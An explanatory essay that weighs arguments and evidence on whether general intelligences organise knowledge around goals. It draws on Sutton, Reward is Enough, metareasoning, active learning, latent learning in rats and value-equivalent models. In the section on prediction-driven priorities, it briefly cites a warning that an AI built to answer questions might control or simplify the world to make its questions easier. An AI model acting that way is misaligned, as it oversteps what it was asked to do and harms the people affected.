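# Do general intelligences organise their knowledge around goals? The arguments, and the evidence from trained models

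## The claim and the terms it depends on

An animal or machine that copes with a complicated world knows only a fraction of what there is to know about it, and organises that knowledge in some way. Researchers in artificial intelligence disagree about what determines how the knowledge is organised. Some think that a general intelligence, meaning one that can achieve many different goals in many different settings, learns, sorts and recalls what it knows according to the goals it is pursuing. Others think that knowledge can be organised around whatever predicts observations well, and that goals matter only when a system uses the knowledge. A goal here is a condition or quantity in the world that a system tries to bring about through its choices, such as a full stomach, a clean kitchen or a won game of chess.

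Large language models have sharpened the disagreement. These neural networks learn by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in huge amounts of text. They can answer questions on almost any subject, even though nobody gives them a goal to achieve in the world during the first stage of their training.

### The case for goals

Richard Sutton, a winner of the 2024 Turing Award, helped found reinforcement learning, the kind of machine learning in which an agent tries actions and learns from a score called the reward. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in the interview *Richard Sutton*, that "having a goal is the essence of intelligence" and that anything without goals is "just a behaving system". He was milder in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, where he named goals as one central part of the mind and learning as another. He takes his definition of intelligence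 from the computer scientist John McCarthy, who called it "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world" in *What is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007). McCarthy wrote that people, many animals and some machines have it in varying kinds and degrees.

Sutton's argument depends on whether an agent can correct its beliefs. An agent with a goal can tell a better action from a worse one, because the better one brings more reward, and so it can test its beliefs and repair them. A language model in conversation gets no such feedback. Sutton argues that without a goal there is no right thing to say, and so no truth that the model's supposed knowledge could be a first guess at. But in the same answer he describes a simpler kind of correction, predicting what will happen and then checking, which needs no goal.

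*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton, 2021) turned the position into the hypothesis that intelligence and all the abilities that go with it serve the maximisation of reward. At each moment t the agent receives an observation Oₜ and picks an action Aₜ = α(Hₜ). Here Hₜ is everything the agent has observed and done so far, and α is its policy, the rule by which it picks an action in each situation. The environment returns the next observation, Oₜ₊₁ = ε(Hₜ, Aₜ, ηₜ), where ηₜ stands for chance. Each observation comes with a single number, the reward, and the agent's objective is to maximise some measure of reward over time, such as the sum or the average per step.

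The paper's main example is a squirrel that acts to minimise hunger. It has to recognise good nuts, understand nuts, plan where to hide them, remember the hiding places and bluff about them so that other animals don't steal the food. Maximising one simple reward therefore requires perception, knowledge, planning, memory and some social skill. Silver and colleagues argue that a rich world contains far more knowledge than any agent can hold, so each agent has to learn what its own circumstances demand. An early human born in the Arctic had to know about polar bears and glaciers, and one born in Africa about lions and savannah. Silver and colleagues also argue that the value of a perceptual distinction depends on what the agent is doing. How bad it is to mistake a crocodile for a log, for example, depends on whether the agent is walking or swimming.

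Silver and colleagues study the problem an agent has to solve, not its internal workings. Their conclusion is about which abilities a reward-maximiser needs, and it could hold however the agent organises its knowledge. They also expect intelligence to be robust to the choice of reward. They say an agent that earns one point per round pebble would come to understand waves and tides, use vehicles, persuade people to help and perhaps build a corporation. If collecting pebbles and collecting nuts require much the same understanding of the world, then the world has shaped that understanding at least as much as the goal has.

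The paper uses reward to represent goals. Reward is the number that scores an agent's behaviour in training, and it need not become the agent's goal. Similarly, natural selection favoured the squirrel's ancestors that had more offspring, but the squirrel's own goal is to find nuts.

Sutton himself keeps reward out of most of what his ideal agent knows. He described to Patel an agent with four parts: a policy, a value function that estimates how well things are going, a perception component that works out where the agent is now, and a transition model that predicts the consequences of actions. This kind of transition model is also called a world model, and OaK, Sutton's proposed agent architecture, includes one too. He said the agent learns the model from all its sensations, by doing things and seeing what happens, and that predicting reward is "a small, crucial part" of it.

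### Patel's reply

Patel opened the interview with the opposing view. He suggested that a network could hardly emulate trillions of tokens of text without building a model of the world, and that language models have the best world models AI has produced. Sutton disagreed with most of this. He replied that such a network can predict what a person would say but not what will happen, and that it only mimics people, who do have a model of the world. Patel pointed out that anyone can ask a language model to predict a user's answer and get a prediction. Sutton granted that the model would respond, but said that it would not be surprised by the actual answer and would not change because of it. Patel asked whether next-token prediction was exactly that, since the model makes a prediction and then updates on the surprise. Sutton regards the next token as the model's own action, and says the model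 fails to predict how the world will respond to it.

Patel then proposed next-token prediction as the model's goal. Sutton rejected this because predicting tokens doesn't influence them, and Patel agreed that it was not a goal about the external world. In a follow-up essay, *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, Patel argued that imitation is reinforcement learning with episodes one token long, in which the network earns reward in proportion to the accuracy of its guess. That may well be right, but such a reward still doesn't give the network a goal.

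He had a better example in mathematics. Models with further reinforcement learning had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and such a model does seem to have the goal of solving the problem correctly. Sutton partly agreed, saying that finding a proof can be a goal and that somebody gives it to the model. But he likened mathematics to standard planning, where the consequences of an action can be computed, whereas an agent in the physical world has to learn them.

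A given goal comes from outside the system for the task at hand, such as a theorem to prove, which might be given in a prompt. A standing goal is one the system carries from one task and context to the next, such as a squirrel's hunger. A model that proves whatever anyone asks it to prove can work towards given goals, but we can't tell from this whether it also has standing goals.

In his essay, Patel concedes that nobody trains language models specifically to predict how their actions will affect the world. He still thinks they have a deep representation of the world, since their training gives them an incentive to form one, and he reports learning about biology, AI and history from them. He argues that the term "world model" should be defined by a model's capabilities rather than by the process that built it. He also says that developers now make a base model that purely imitates, then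 use reinforcement learning to turn it into a coherent agent with goals. On this account, the model acquires knowledge before it has goals. His evidence is his own experience as a user, which is weaker than controlled tests of what prediction-trained models know.

Sutton combines two separate criticisms of language models, that they lack a goal and that they do not learn from interaction with the world. McGill University course slides on *Reward is Enough* distinguish goals from interaction when they suggest "Interaction + Goals are enough" as a better title. A system could act, observe the consequences and correct its predictions solely to make them more accurate. It would then have the interaction that Sutton asks for, but no goal in the world would shape its knowledge.

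### Three claims in one

The thesis that general intelligences organise their knowledge around goals contains three claims. The acquisition claim is that goals determine what a general intelligence learns and thinks about. The encoding claim is that goals determine which distinctions and categories its stored knowledge contains. The use claim is that goals determine which stored knowledge it calls up and acts on at a given moment. Any one of these claims can be true while the other two are false.

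A courier knows her delivery district in detail but has never been to the museum quarter. Her job determined what she learned, so the acquisition claim is true of her. What she has stored may still be ordinary geography, made of street names, junctions and distances, which a friend could use just as well to find a dentist. And on her day off, when she has nothing to deliver, seeing a familiar corner reminds her of the loading bay behind it, so her surroundings prompt the memory rather than her goals.

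A tourist on a coach sees whatever passes the window, regardless of his goals. But he sorts it into "worth a visit" and "not worth a visit", so a street of banks and a street of warehouses count as the same thing to him. His goal of sightseeing has determined his categories, as the encoding claim requires. Years later, a tune reminds him of a cathedral he saw on the trip, though he wants nothing from it at the time.

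A mapmaker surveys every street by the same rule and records positions and connections for anyone who may need them. When her child falls ill, she looks up only the quickest way to the hospital. Of the three claims, only the use claim fits her. Making a map is itself a goal, and every map leaves something out, but her goal does not favour one destination over another, and a courier and a tourist can both use the result. Like her map, knowledge is goal-neutral to the degree that its encoding follows how the world works or what predicts well, and that it can be used for many different goals.

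Programs show the same range. McCarthy describes planning programs that work out a strategy from general facts about the world, especially the effects of actions, together with facts about the situation and a statement of a goal. The general facts can stay the same when the goal changes. MYCIN, a 1974 program that diagnosed bacterial infections of the blood, was instead organised around its task. Its categories included bacteria, symptoms and treatments, but not patients, doctors, death or recovery. McCarthy reports that it beat medical students and practising doctors within its limits, but its builders had forced what the experts told them into a framework fixed in advance. The two designs show that an engineer can build competent software either way, but they don't show how a system will organise its knowledge when it learns for itself.

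Sutton and Patel disagree less about these claims than their interview suggests. The capacity argument in *Reward is enough* supports the acquisition claim. Sutton's point that goals make some actions better than others is about how knowledge is used, and Patel can fully accept it. The crocodile example is the closest to an argument for the encoding claim, since an agent that spends its life swimming might draw its categories differently. But an agent could also keep one concept of a crocodile and weigh it differently on land and in water. If anything, Sutton's account of the transition model counts against the encoding claim.

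### Behaviour and structure

The encoding claim is about a system's internal structure, and behaviour is an uncertain guide to that structure. *Behavior versus structure*, a short text from research on the theory of agents, treats behaviour as a mathematical function, a set of input-output pairs that doesn't specify how each output is produced. The expressions x + x and 2x define the same function using different operations, and quicksort and bubblesort put any list in the same order by different steps. Every computable function has infinitely many algorithms that compute it.

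Behaviour is goal-directed if it reliably brings about some condition. Goal-directed structure consists of internal parts that represent a goal and use it, with knowledge of the world, to select actions. A chess program may select its moves by search, which means comparing possible actions or plans by their predicted results before choosing one. An enormous table that stores a reply to every position could produce the same moves without search. The difference matters when inputs change because, as *Behavior versus structure* points out, agent-like structure implies that the behaviour will carry over to other inputs, while agent-like behaviour on some inputs does not.

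Sutton defines having a goal in behavioural terms. In *The Definition of Intelligence* (2016), he borrowed from the philosopher Daniel Dennett the idea that a system has a goal when an observer finds it useful to see it that way. His *John McCarthy's definition of intelligence* (2020) defines a goal-achieving system as one that people understand better through its outcomes than through its mechanisms. A thermostat therefore has a goal for the householder, who sees it as trying to keep the room warm, but not for the repairer, who sees it as a mechanism. By this criterion a language model could also have a goal for one observer and none for another, which is hard to reconcile with Sutton's flat denial in the interview that language models have goals. The criterion deliberately excludes mechanisms, so it cannot show how a system stores its knowledge.

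Researchers study the mechanisms in a trained network with tools such as probes and activation patching. A probe is a small classifier trained to read a piece of information, such as the position of a target in a maze, from the network's internal activity. If the probe succeeds, the information is there, but the network may not use it. In activation patching, researchers replace part of that activity, for instance with activity from a run with a different target, to see whether the network's behaviour changes.

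### What the definition leaves open

McCarthy's definition settles part of the dispute before anyone examines a system. If intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, then a system that can achieve none is unintelligent, however much it knows. Other work on the goal side makes the same assumption. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, collected experts' informal definitions of human intelligence, extracted their essential features and turned these into a general measure, which rates an agent by how well it achieves goals across a wide range of environments. Silver and colleagues begin from McCarthy's sentence, let reward stand for goals and measure success by reward, and these choices guarantee some connection between reward and intelligence. In a discussion that AIhub published, an interviewer asked Sutton whether an agent that maximises reward in a general enough context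 would become generally intelligent. Sutton agreed that this was a fair summary, and added that intelligence is "just the computational part of the ability to achieve goals".

Pei Wang's definition of intelligence, "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources", does not mention goals, so a critic who starts from it can deny Sutton's premise without contradiction. *Discretionarily Constrained Adaptation Under Insufficient Knowledge & Resources* (Thórisson, 2020) discusses this definition.

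Even McCarthy's definition supports less than Sutton concludes from it. A system can have the ability to achieve goals without having any goals of its own. Route-planning software has some of this ability, because it can find the way to any address a driver types in, but it has no destination of its own. Goals supplied by someone else are therefore enough to meet the definition. The definition also doesn't specify the form in which the software stores its map.

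That form of the claim has to be tested against evidence, and the useful cases are systems that anyone would agree can achieve many goals. One question is whether two networks trained in the same world for different goals learn to draw the same distinctions. Another is whether a network given a new goal can use what it has already learned or has to learn about the world again. A third is whether the network retains any representation of a goal after the task is over.

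## Choosing what to learn and what to think about

A learner with limited time and memory has to attend to some things and ignore the rest, and according to the acquisition claim, its goals determine which. One argument for the claim starts from the physicist Satosi Watanabe's ugly duckling theorem, which implies that a learner with no preference among features would find any two things as alike as any other two.

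Suppose a world contains n distinct objects. A predicate is anything that can be true or false of an object, such as "is white", and we count two predicates as one if they are true of exactly the same objects. Each predicate then corresponds to a set of objects, so there are 2ⁿ predicates. A predicate that is true of two given objects can be true or false of each of the other n − 2, so every pair of objects shares exactly 2ⁿ⁻² predicates.

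Two swans and a duckling are three objects, so there are 2³ = 8 predicates. One is true of no bird, three are true of a single bird, three of a pair, and one of all three birds. The swans share two predicates, the one true of only them and the one true of all three birds. The first swan and the duckling also share two, the one true of all three birds and the one true of only that pair, which could easily be an ordinary one such as "is on the left bank".

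The swans are more like each other than like the duckling only if some predicates count for more than others. Suppose that only the swans are white, and that "is white" has a weight of 5 while the other seven predicates have a weight of 1 each. The predicates that the two swans share then have a total weight of 5 + 1 = 6, while those that either swan shares with the duckling have a total weight of 1 + 1 = 2.

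In *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?*, Blumson tried several ways to exclude most of these predicates on the grounds that they aren't real properties, and found that these restrictions fail too. Under the philosopher David Armstrong's rules for what counts as a property, for example, each thing has only one, so no two different things have any in common. Blumson prefers to give predicates different weights, and notes that philosophers disagree about where the weights come from. For Nelson Goodman they are degrees of importance to us, and for David Lewis they are degrees of naturalness, which belong to the world. If Goodman is right, what resembles what depends partly on our interests.

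Psychology gives Goodman some support. In *Respects for Similarity* (1993), Douglas Medin and colleagues quoted an earlier finding that the weight of a feature varies with the context and the task, so there is no unique answer to how similar two things are. For example, if stripes are given enough weight, a barber's pole is more similar to a zebra than a horse is.

Still, a learner could weight features by how well they predict other features. Having feathers predicts a beak and eggs, while being on the left bank predicts almost nothing, and a learner can discover this without wanting anything from birds. Prediction does not supply all the weights, though. *Epistemological Relativity* (Watanabe, 1986) groups Watanabe's theorem with Goodman's puzzle about "grue". An emerald is grue if someone examines it before a certain date and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Every emerald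 examined so far is both green and grue, but the two predicates lead to conflicting predictions about emeralds dug up after the date. To predict that those will be green, a learner has to favour "green" already, perhaps because it is simpler. The learner therefore needs a preference that it did not get from experience, but this can be a preference for simple hypotheses rather than a goal such as getting food.

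### What a calculation is worth

An intelligence also has to prioritise what it thinks about. When the chess computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov by 3.5 games to 2.5, it evaluated 200 million positions per second and Kasparov about three. He could keep the match close only by choosing well which positions to evaluate.

Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald worked out a theory of such choices in papers that include *Principles of metareasoning* (1991). They treat a calculation as a kind of action, with a benefit and a cost. The idea has older roots, which *Selecting Computations* (2012) traces to Matheson's work of 1968 and to Howard's theory of 1966 about the value of information. De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, write Russell and Wefald's value of computation as

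VOC(c, b) = E[ max_a′ E[U(a′) | b′] − max_a E[U(a) | b] ] − cost(c)

b stands for the agent's present beliefs, c for a calculation it could do, and b′ for its beliefs afterwards. U(a) is the utility of action a, meaning how good its result would be. The first term inside the brackets is the value of the action that will look best after the calculation, and the second is the value of the action that looks best now. The outer E averages over the calculation's possible results. An agent should do the calculation with the highest value, and when no calculation has a positive value, it should stop thinking and act.

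Suppose a fruit seller can take her stall to market A, where she expects to earn 10, or to market B, where she expects to earn 8. Her estimate for B averages a 0.25 chance of earning 14 and a 0.75 chance of earning 6, and she could find out which she would earn by working through last year's accounts. Without this calculation, she goes to A and expects to earn 10. With it, she goes to B if she would earn 14 there and to A otherwise, so on average she earns 0.25 × 14 + 0.75 × 10 = 11. The calculation raises her expected earnings by 1, so she should do it if it costs her less than that.

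Now suppose she is going to market A to meet her sister and doesn't care what she earns. Nothing in the accounts could change her choice, so doing the calculation would only waste her time. Which facts are worth knowing therefore depends on her goal, as the acquisition claim requires.

Russell and Wefald tested the idea on the board game Othello in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*. Their program picked its search steps in order of estimated utility. It soundly beat a program using alpha-beta search, a standard method that skips moves that cannot affect the result, and it examined far fewer positions. Both programs judged positions by the same evaluation function, so the advantage came from how the program chose its search steps.

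De Sabbata and colleagues applied the formula to language models. They gave two Llama models 4,096 training questions in science, common sense, mathematics and logic, and had each model write four chains of reasoning per question. Each chain z for a question x with correct answer y earned the reward

log π(y | z, x) − log π(y | x) − 0.1 × (number of tokens in z)

where π is the probability that the model gives to the answer, with or without the reasoning. A chain scores well if it makes the model more confident of the correct answer and is short. De Sabbata and colleagues discarded the chains that scored below the average for their question, trained the model on the rest, and repeated this for five rounds. They compared the result with STaR, a method that trains only on chains that reach the correct answer, whatever their length.

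| Model | Accuracy, STaR | Accuracy, with cost of thinking | Tokens, STaR | Tokens, with cost of thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 47.4% | 50.1% | 222.7 | 170.8 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 61.9% | 63.5% | 215.1 | 146.2 |

The accuracy gains are small, and the margins of error overlap with STaR's, but the models clearly reasoned less and were at least as accurate. They also cut more of their reasoning on the easy questions, so they had learned something about when reasoning helps.

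The "utility" in this experiment measures how well the model predicts a given answer and includes nothing about the state of the world. The formula needs a quantity for U, which can be the accuracy of a prediction or the takings of a fruit stall. In Russell and Wefald's Othello program, it was the prospect of winning. Their theory describes how an agent can think efficiently for the sake of U, whatever U is, so it can't show that U has to be a goal in the world.

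No real agent can follow the formula exactly, either. *Improving Human Decision-Making by Discovering Efficient Strategies for Hierarchical Planning* (2021) describes the value of computation as intractable in general. A common shortcut is to value each calculation as if it were the last one before acting. This undervalues any calculation that helps only in combination with another, and Russell and Wefald showed that the assumption does not hold in general, despite their success at Othello. Working out what to think about also takes thought. According to *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018), an agent that already reasons well will in many settings do worse with perfect metareasoning than with none, because it uses more computation to reach the same answer. So we should expect real minds to rely on rules of thumb that take little computation, such as sticking to a plan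 once they have made it, and these rules need not mention the goals they serve.

The fruit seller's case also assumes that she has only one decision to make. If there is a 30% chance that she will care about earnings next week, and the accounts will still be accurate then, working through them today is worth 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 to her, even though they are irrelevant to today's goal. A general intelligence has many possible future goals and usually can't tell which it will have. The more goals it averages over, the less its priorities depend on any one of them, and the more it favours facts that are useful for almost any goal.

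### Choosing the data

In the essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern Branwen argues more broadly that agent AIs will be better than tool AIs at learning and inference as well as at acting. A tool AI only answers questions and leaves all action to people, as a route planner does, while an agent AI acts for itself. Gwern was responding to some people's hope that tools would be a safe substitute for agents. He expects agents to do better because the methods that let a system choose actions also let it choose which data to learn from, how long to compute and what to look up.

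His short proof relies on the fact that an agent can always decline to act, so it can match a tool when acting doesn't help and do better when it does. He adds that the agent needs enough data to learn when to stop acting, and a long enough horizon to make up for what it loses by exploring. The proof therefore covers what an agent could achieve eventually, and doesn't rule out a tool learning faster with the same resources.

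The evidence from statistics is stronger. Suppose a learner has to find a threshold between 0 and 1, with every point below it labelled "no" and every point above it labelled "yes". If the points are random, the learner needs on the order of 1,000 labels to locate the threshold to within 0.001. If it can choose the points, it can request the label for 0.5, then for the middle of whichever half must contain the threshold, and so on, and ten labels are enough. Researchers call this active learning. In general, for an acceptable error ε, it reduces the number of labels needed from the order of 1/ε to the order of log(1/ε). Gwern gives the everyday example of an image classifier that has 99 photos of dogs and one of a cat, and so needs more photos of cats.

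These learners choose their data without having any goal about the world. The threshold-finder picks the question whose answer is most uncertain, and it would pick the same questions whether the threshold separated edible mushrooms from poisonous ones or cheap houses from expensive ones. Gwern calls such a system agent-like because it makes choices, which is reasonable for his purpose, but a system can choose its questions well with no goal beyond learning the answers.

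Some of Gwern's other cases do involve a goal. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves in human games, then played against itself to win. This self-play took it from professional to superhuman strength and to positions that never occur in the human games. Nobody could train a robot arm to grip from a collection of random movements, since hardly any of them would end in a grip. The arm has to repeat its best attempt so far with variations. Gwern argues that possible sequences of actions multiply exponentially and nearly all of them are useless, so a learner has to steer towards the valuable ones. In those settings a goal is a better guide to what to investigate than uncertainty alone, because endlessly many things are uncertain but not worth investigating.

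Medical trials show how the two priorities lead to different ways of assigning patients. If researchers want an accurate estimate of every drug's effect, they should give more patients to whichever drug's effect is hardest to measure. If they only want to find the best drug, they should drop a drug as soon as it clearly can't be the best, even if they don't yet know exactly how bad it is. Both designs adapt to the data, and each beats a fixed plan for its own purpose. But they leave the researchers with different knowledge, and the choice of data depends on wanting to find the best drug only in the second design.

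Gwern concedes that systems that make all these choices are harder to build, can need far more computation to train, and may use up data in learning how to choose. He still expects them to win in the long run.

### Choosing the next thought

Steven Byrnes, who studies how brain-like AI might work, thinks the brain learns to generate valuable thoughts by the same kind of trial and error through which it learns valuable actions. In his model, one part of the brain generates a thought, such as "I'm going to eat candy right now". Other parts predict what would follow from it, such as a sweet taste, and older circuits combine these predictions with signals such as hunger and pain into a single judgement of good or bad. If the judgement is good, the thought persists, leads to further thoughts and may start to move the muscles. If it is bad, the brain drops the thought and generates another. Someone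 who thinks "I'll go to the gym", and then "what if I went to the café instead?", is comparing two plans one after the other, and the brain keeps the one it judges better.

He presents this as his own view, not as a consensus in neuroscience, and he bases it partly on introspection. There is some related evidence from animals. Recordings from rats at a fork in a maze suggest that they imagine one route and then the other before choosing. *Static and Dynamic Values of Computation in MCTS* (2020) mentions a proposal that animals replay memories with a high computation value, meaning those most likely to improve their later choices.

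If Byrnes is right, goals strongly influence what a brain thinks about, but only within limits set by prediction. Nobody can see a cat on an empty desk by wanting to, because the brain learns its model of the world by predicting what it will sense. Byrnes has a good argument for keeping goals out of this learning. If a person's brain changed all of its connections after every bad event to make that event less likely, it could learn the wrong lesson. Suppose the person woke up in a tent, saw a huge spider and panicked. The brain might learn to avoid camping, but it might equally learn not to recognise spiders, since that would also have prevented the panic. A creature that wants to survive therefore needs some learning that its desires don't affect.

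Even the choice of what to practise may need its own reward signal. In Byrnes's example, a young songbird needs more reward the better it sounds in order to improve its song. But when it decides whether to practise or look for food, practice should be more rewarding the worse it sounds, because a bad singer has more to gain. According to Byrnes, evolution solved this problem by giving different signals to different parts of the bird's brain, though both signals serve singing.

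### Priorities that come from prediction

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber has proposed since the early 1990s that room for improvement can drive learning in general. The crudest version rewards an agent for finding things it predicts badly. Such an agent will keep watching a television that shows random static, because it can never predict the next frame. Schmidhuber's remedy is to reward progress, measured as either a fall in prediction error or an improvement in how far the agent can compress what it has observed. Static gives no progress because it can't be compressed, and a fully familiar room gives none either. The agent moves on to whatever it can currently learn most from, which ranks experiences quite strictly without reference to food, money or winning.

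Like the mapmaker's survey, this serves no particular goal in the world. But the difference between improving predictions and pursuing such a goal can disappear once the agent can act. Gwern notes Nick Bostrom's warning that a machine built to answer questions could make them easier by simplifying or controlling the things they are about. An agent rewarded for low prediction error might similarly try to make the world more predictable. Rewarding it for improving its predictions weakens that incentive, because a predictable world soon leaves it nothing to learn.

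*DeepJEPA* (2026) describes a world model that uses prediction error to decide how much to think. A separate planner proposes sequences of actions, and the model predicts where each step will lead and can refine each prediction up to four times. Ideally it would refine a prediction only when doing so would lead the planner to a better decision, and *DeepJEPA* states Russell and Wefald's formula in those terms. But the improvement in the decision can't be observed during training, so the model learns instead from how much each refinement reduced its prediction error. It keeps refining while the expected reduction exceeds a threshold. The planner therefore has a goal, but the part of the system that controls refinement uses only prediction error. This is an imperfect substitute for decision quality, because the model can refine details that make no difference to the plan.

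The computer scientist Boaz Barak gave a different reply to Gwern. He accepts that agents are useful and that people will build them, but he thinks it is hard to find a better way to turn computation into intelligence than training a large model to predict a fixed set of data. He compares the resulting model, which chooses neither its data nor its goals, to a forklift. By his account, next-token prediction took 99.9% of the computation for GPT-3.5, OpenAI's 2022 model, and a light adapter then turned the predictor into a chatbot.

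Barak's figure is old, and developers have since made much more use of reinforcement learning, so it is not a reliable guide to the models of 2026. A training stage's share of computation is also a poor measure of its contribution, because a short final stage could matter a great deal. His example is still a serious problem for the acquisition claim, because GPT-3.5 learned an enormous amount about the world from data it had no part in choosing.

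A defender of the claim can answer that people had already chosen what the model would learn from, since they wrote about things that mattered to them and engineers then filtered the text. This is true, and it may explain why the data was so rich, but the claim is about the goals of the system that learns, not other people's goals. Gwern's complaint about such data seems to me the better objection, though it concerns quality. Experts avoid the stupidest mistakes, so a record of what they do contains few examples of how those mistakes turn out, and a model that learns only from that record will have gaps there.

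Animals can learn without a reward too. Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik (1930) ran three groups of hungry rats through a maze with 14 choice points, once a day for 17 days, and counted an error whenever a rat entered a blind alley. The first group found food at the end every day, and their errors fell steadily. The second group never found any, and their errors fell only a little. The third group found no food for the first ten days and performed much like the second. They found food from day 11, and on day 12, after a single rewarded run, their errors dropped to about the level of the first group.

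One meal cannot have taught the rats the way through 14 choices, so they must have learned much of the layout during the ten days when the maze had no food. Psychologists call this latent learning because it stayed hidden until the rats had a reason to show it. The rats still had some goals during those days. They were hungry, they may have been looking for a way out, and curiosity may have kept them moving. But the goal of reaching food at the end of the maze did not guide what they learned, and once they had that goal, they could use what they already knew. Language models may be similar.

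A learner with limited resources therefore needs some way to weight what matters, and a goal about the world is only one source of that weighting. It can also come from simplicity, uncertainty, progress in prediction, or other people who select the data. The acquisition claim doesn't hold for every possible general intelligence, but it often holds as a claim about efficiency. It holds most clearly for an agent with one known goal, little time, and many things it could learn that wouldn't help it reach that goal. An agent that expects to need its knowledge for many goals, and doesn't know which, has much less reason to let its present goal decide what it learns.

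## Simplifying the world for one goal or for many

An agent that knows what to learn still has to store it in some form. According to the encoding claim, the agent's goals determine which distinctions it stores.

Imagine a robot in a building with 25 cells in a five-by-five grid. The robot may or may not be holding a key, a lamp may be on or off, and the walls may be painted in one of three colours. A state is a complete description of the situation at one moment, so there are 25 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 300 possible states.

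If the robot's only goal is to leave by a locked door, it has to know where it is and whether it has the key, which gives 25 × 2 = 50 combinations. It can treat the six states that differ only in the lamp and the wall colour as one, because the best action is the same in all six. If its only goal is to light the lamp, which it can reach without the key, it needs to know its position and whether the lamp is lit, which gives a different set of 50 combinations. The encoding claim is true of both robots, but the first cannot represent whether the lamp is lit, and the second cannot represent whether it is holding the key.

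A robot that must serve either goal on request has to track its position, the key and the lamp, which gives 100 combinations. If its owner adds a third goal that depends on colour, such as going to whichever of three chargers matches the walls, the robot must distinguish all 300 states. Its description of the building is then the same as one made without any of these goals in mind. A narrow goal lets an agent compress its knowledge, and adding more goals pushes that knowledge towards a goal-neutral description.

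Having several goals favours a shared description but doesn't require one, because the robot could keep a separate description for each goal. These would have 50, 50 and 75 states, or 175 in total, compared with 300 for the shared description. But the robot would then have to learn the layout of the building three times, and again for every further goal. The shared description stays at 300 states as long as new goals depend on the same features. The robot can also store position, key, lamp and colour as four separate features, with 25 + 2 + 2 + 3 = 32 possible values in total, and combine them when needed instead of listing all 300 states.

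### How much an agent can safely ignore

A state abstraction is a simplified description that treats some different situations as the same. In 2006, Li, Walsh and Littman brought together earlier work on state abstractions and defined five kinds, which differ in what they preserve. Walsh, Li and Littman list what each kind guarantees in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*. In the table below, the value of an action is the total reward the agent can expect after taking it.

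| What the abstraction preserves | Does planning with it give the best policy? | Does learning by trial and error give the best policy? |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards and the effects of actions | Yes | Yes |
| The value of every action under every policy | Yes | Yes |
| The value of every action under the best policy | Yes | Yes |
| The best action and its value | Yes | Yes, though the value estimates may never settle |
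| The best action only | Not always | Not always |

*Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with State Abstraction* (2022) defines the strictest kind, in the first row, as grouping two states only if each action earns the same reward in both and leads to the same groups of states with the same probabilities. Reward is part of this definition, so even the strictest of the five kinds depends on the goal. The door robot could still ignore the lamp, which never affects its reward or its movements. To keep the lamp in the description, the robot would have to preserve the dynamics of everything in the building, whether or not they affected its reward.

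The loosest kind merges all the cells from which the robot should go north into a single state. This is enough for following a known route but not for planning, because a cell one step from the door looks the same as a cell four steps away, and a robot choosing between two routes needs to know which is shorter.

Walsh and colleagues make a similar point with an agent that moves around a grid that also has a colour and a counter. One action changes the colour, with a penalty that depends on the current colour, and another changes the counter, with a fixed penalty. If the abstraction has to preserve the value of every action, the agent must keep track of its two coordinates and the colour. If only the best action and its value matter, it can ignore the colour, which affects only the penalty for an action it shouldn't take. If only the best action matters, a single coordinate is enough, but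 an agent that plans with that coordinate alone in a new grid of the same type gets a worse policy. So the distinctions an agent needs for one goal can depend on whether it has to plan and whether it has to know how bad its worse options are.

Walsh and colleagues also propose a method for transferring an abstraction to new tasks. Their algorithm solves a sample of tasks, works out which features each one needs, and keeps every feature that at least one of them needed, as happened with the robot when its owner added goals. They prove that the guarantees in the table carry over if the sample is large. If the sample is small or a new task is unusual, the algorithm may have discarded a feature that the agent needs.

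### Models that predict only what affects value

The usual way to build an agent that plans is to train a world model to predict what happens next as accurately as possible, and then plan with it. *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) argues that this wastes capacity, and that an agent with limited memory should fit its model to how the model will be used. This is the encoding claim stated as engineering advice.

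Their definition starts from a standard step in planning, the Bellman update:

T[v](s) = E[ r(s, A) + γ v(S′) ]

Here s is the present state, A is the action the policy picks, r is the reward for it, and S′ is the state that follows. The function v gives every state a number, such as an estimate of its value, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Two models are value equivalent for a given set of policies and set of functions v if they produce the same updates for every policy paired with every function in those sets, even if the models differ in all other ways.

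Suppose that opening a door leads to a red, a green or a blue room with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The red and green rooms are worth 10 to the agent and the blue room is worth nothing, so opening the door is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 on average. A model with probabilities of 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 is badly wrong about the rooms, but it also gives 8, so it serves this agent as well as the true probabilities would. Now suppose the agent gains a second goal, for which only the red room is worth 10. For that goal, opening the door is worth 5 on average, but the wrong model gives 1. Any model that gets both the 8 and the 5 right must have the true probabilities.

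Grimm and colleagues prove that this happens in general. As the sets of policies and functions grow, the set of value-equivalent models shrinks, until only the true model is left. For a world with S states and A actions whose rewards are known, the number of quantities that remain free is at most

S × (S × A − m × k)

where m is the number of independent policies and k is the number of independent functions. In the robot's building, with 300 states and, say, five actions, a transition model contains 299 × 300 × 5 = 448,500 free quantities before any constraints. Five policies, one for each action, and 150 independent functions reduce this to at most 225,000. With 300 functions nothing is free, and the agent's model has to be true in every detail.

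The functions have to be independent, meaning that none of them is a sum of multiples of the others. If a second goal makes every state exactly twice as valuable as the first did, it adds no constraint. An agent could therefore have many goals that all depend on the same few facts, and still ignore everything else. However, an agent with a single goal gets a new value function whenever it considers a different policy, so one goal can rule out more wrong models than the door example suggests.

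Grimm and colleagues gathered data from an agent that acted at random. They trained one model to predict states and another to be value equivalent, used each to find a policy, and tested the policies in the real environment. The tasks, all small, were moving through four rooms, playing a simple catching game, and balancing a pole on a cart. The value-equivalent models that used the value functions of randomly generated policies as targets did better than the state-predicting models in every comparison reported for the rooms and the catching game. The advantage was greatest when the models had the least capacity.

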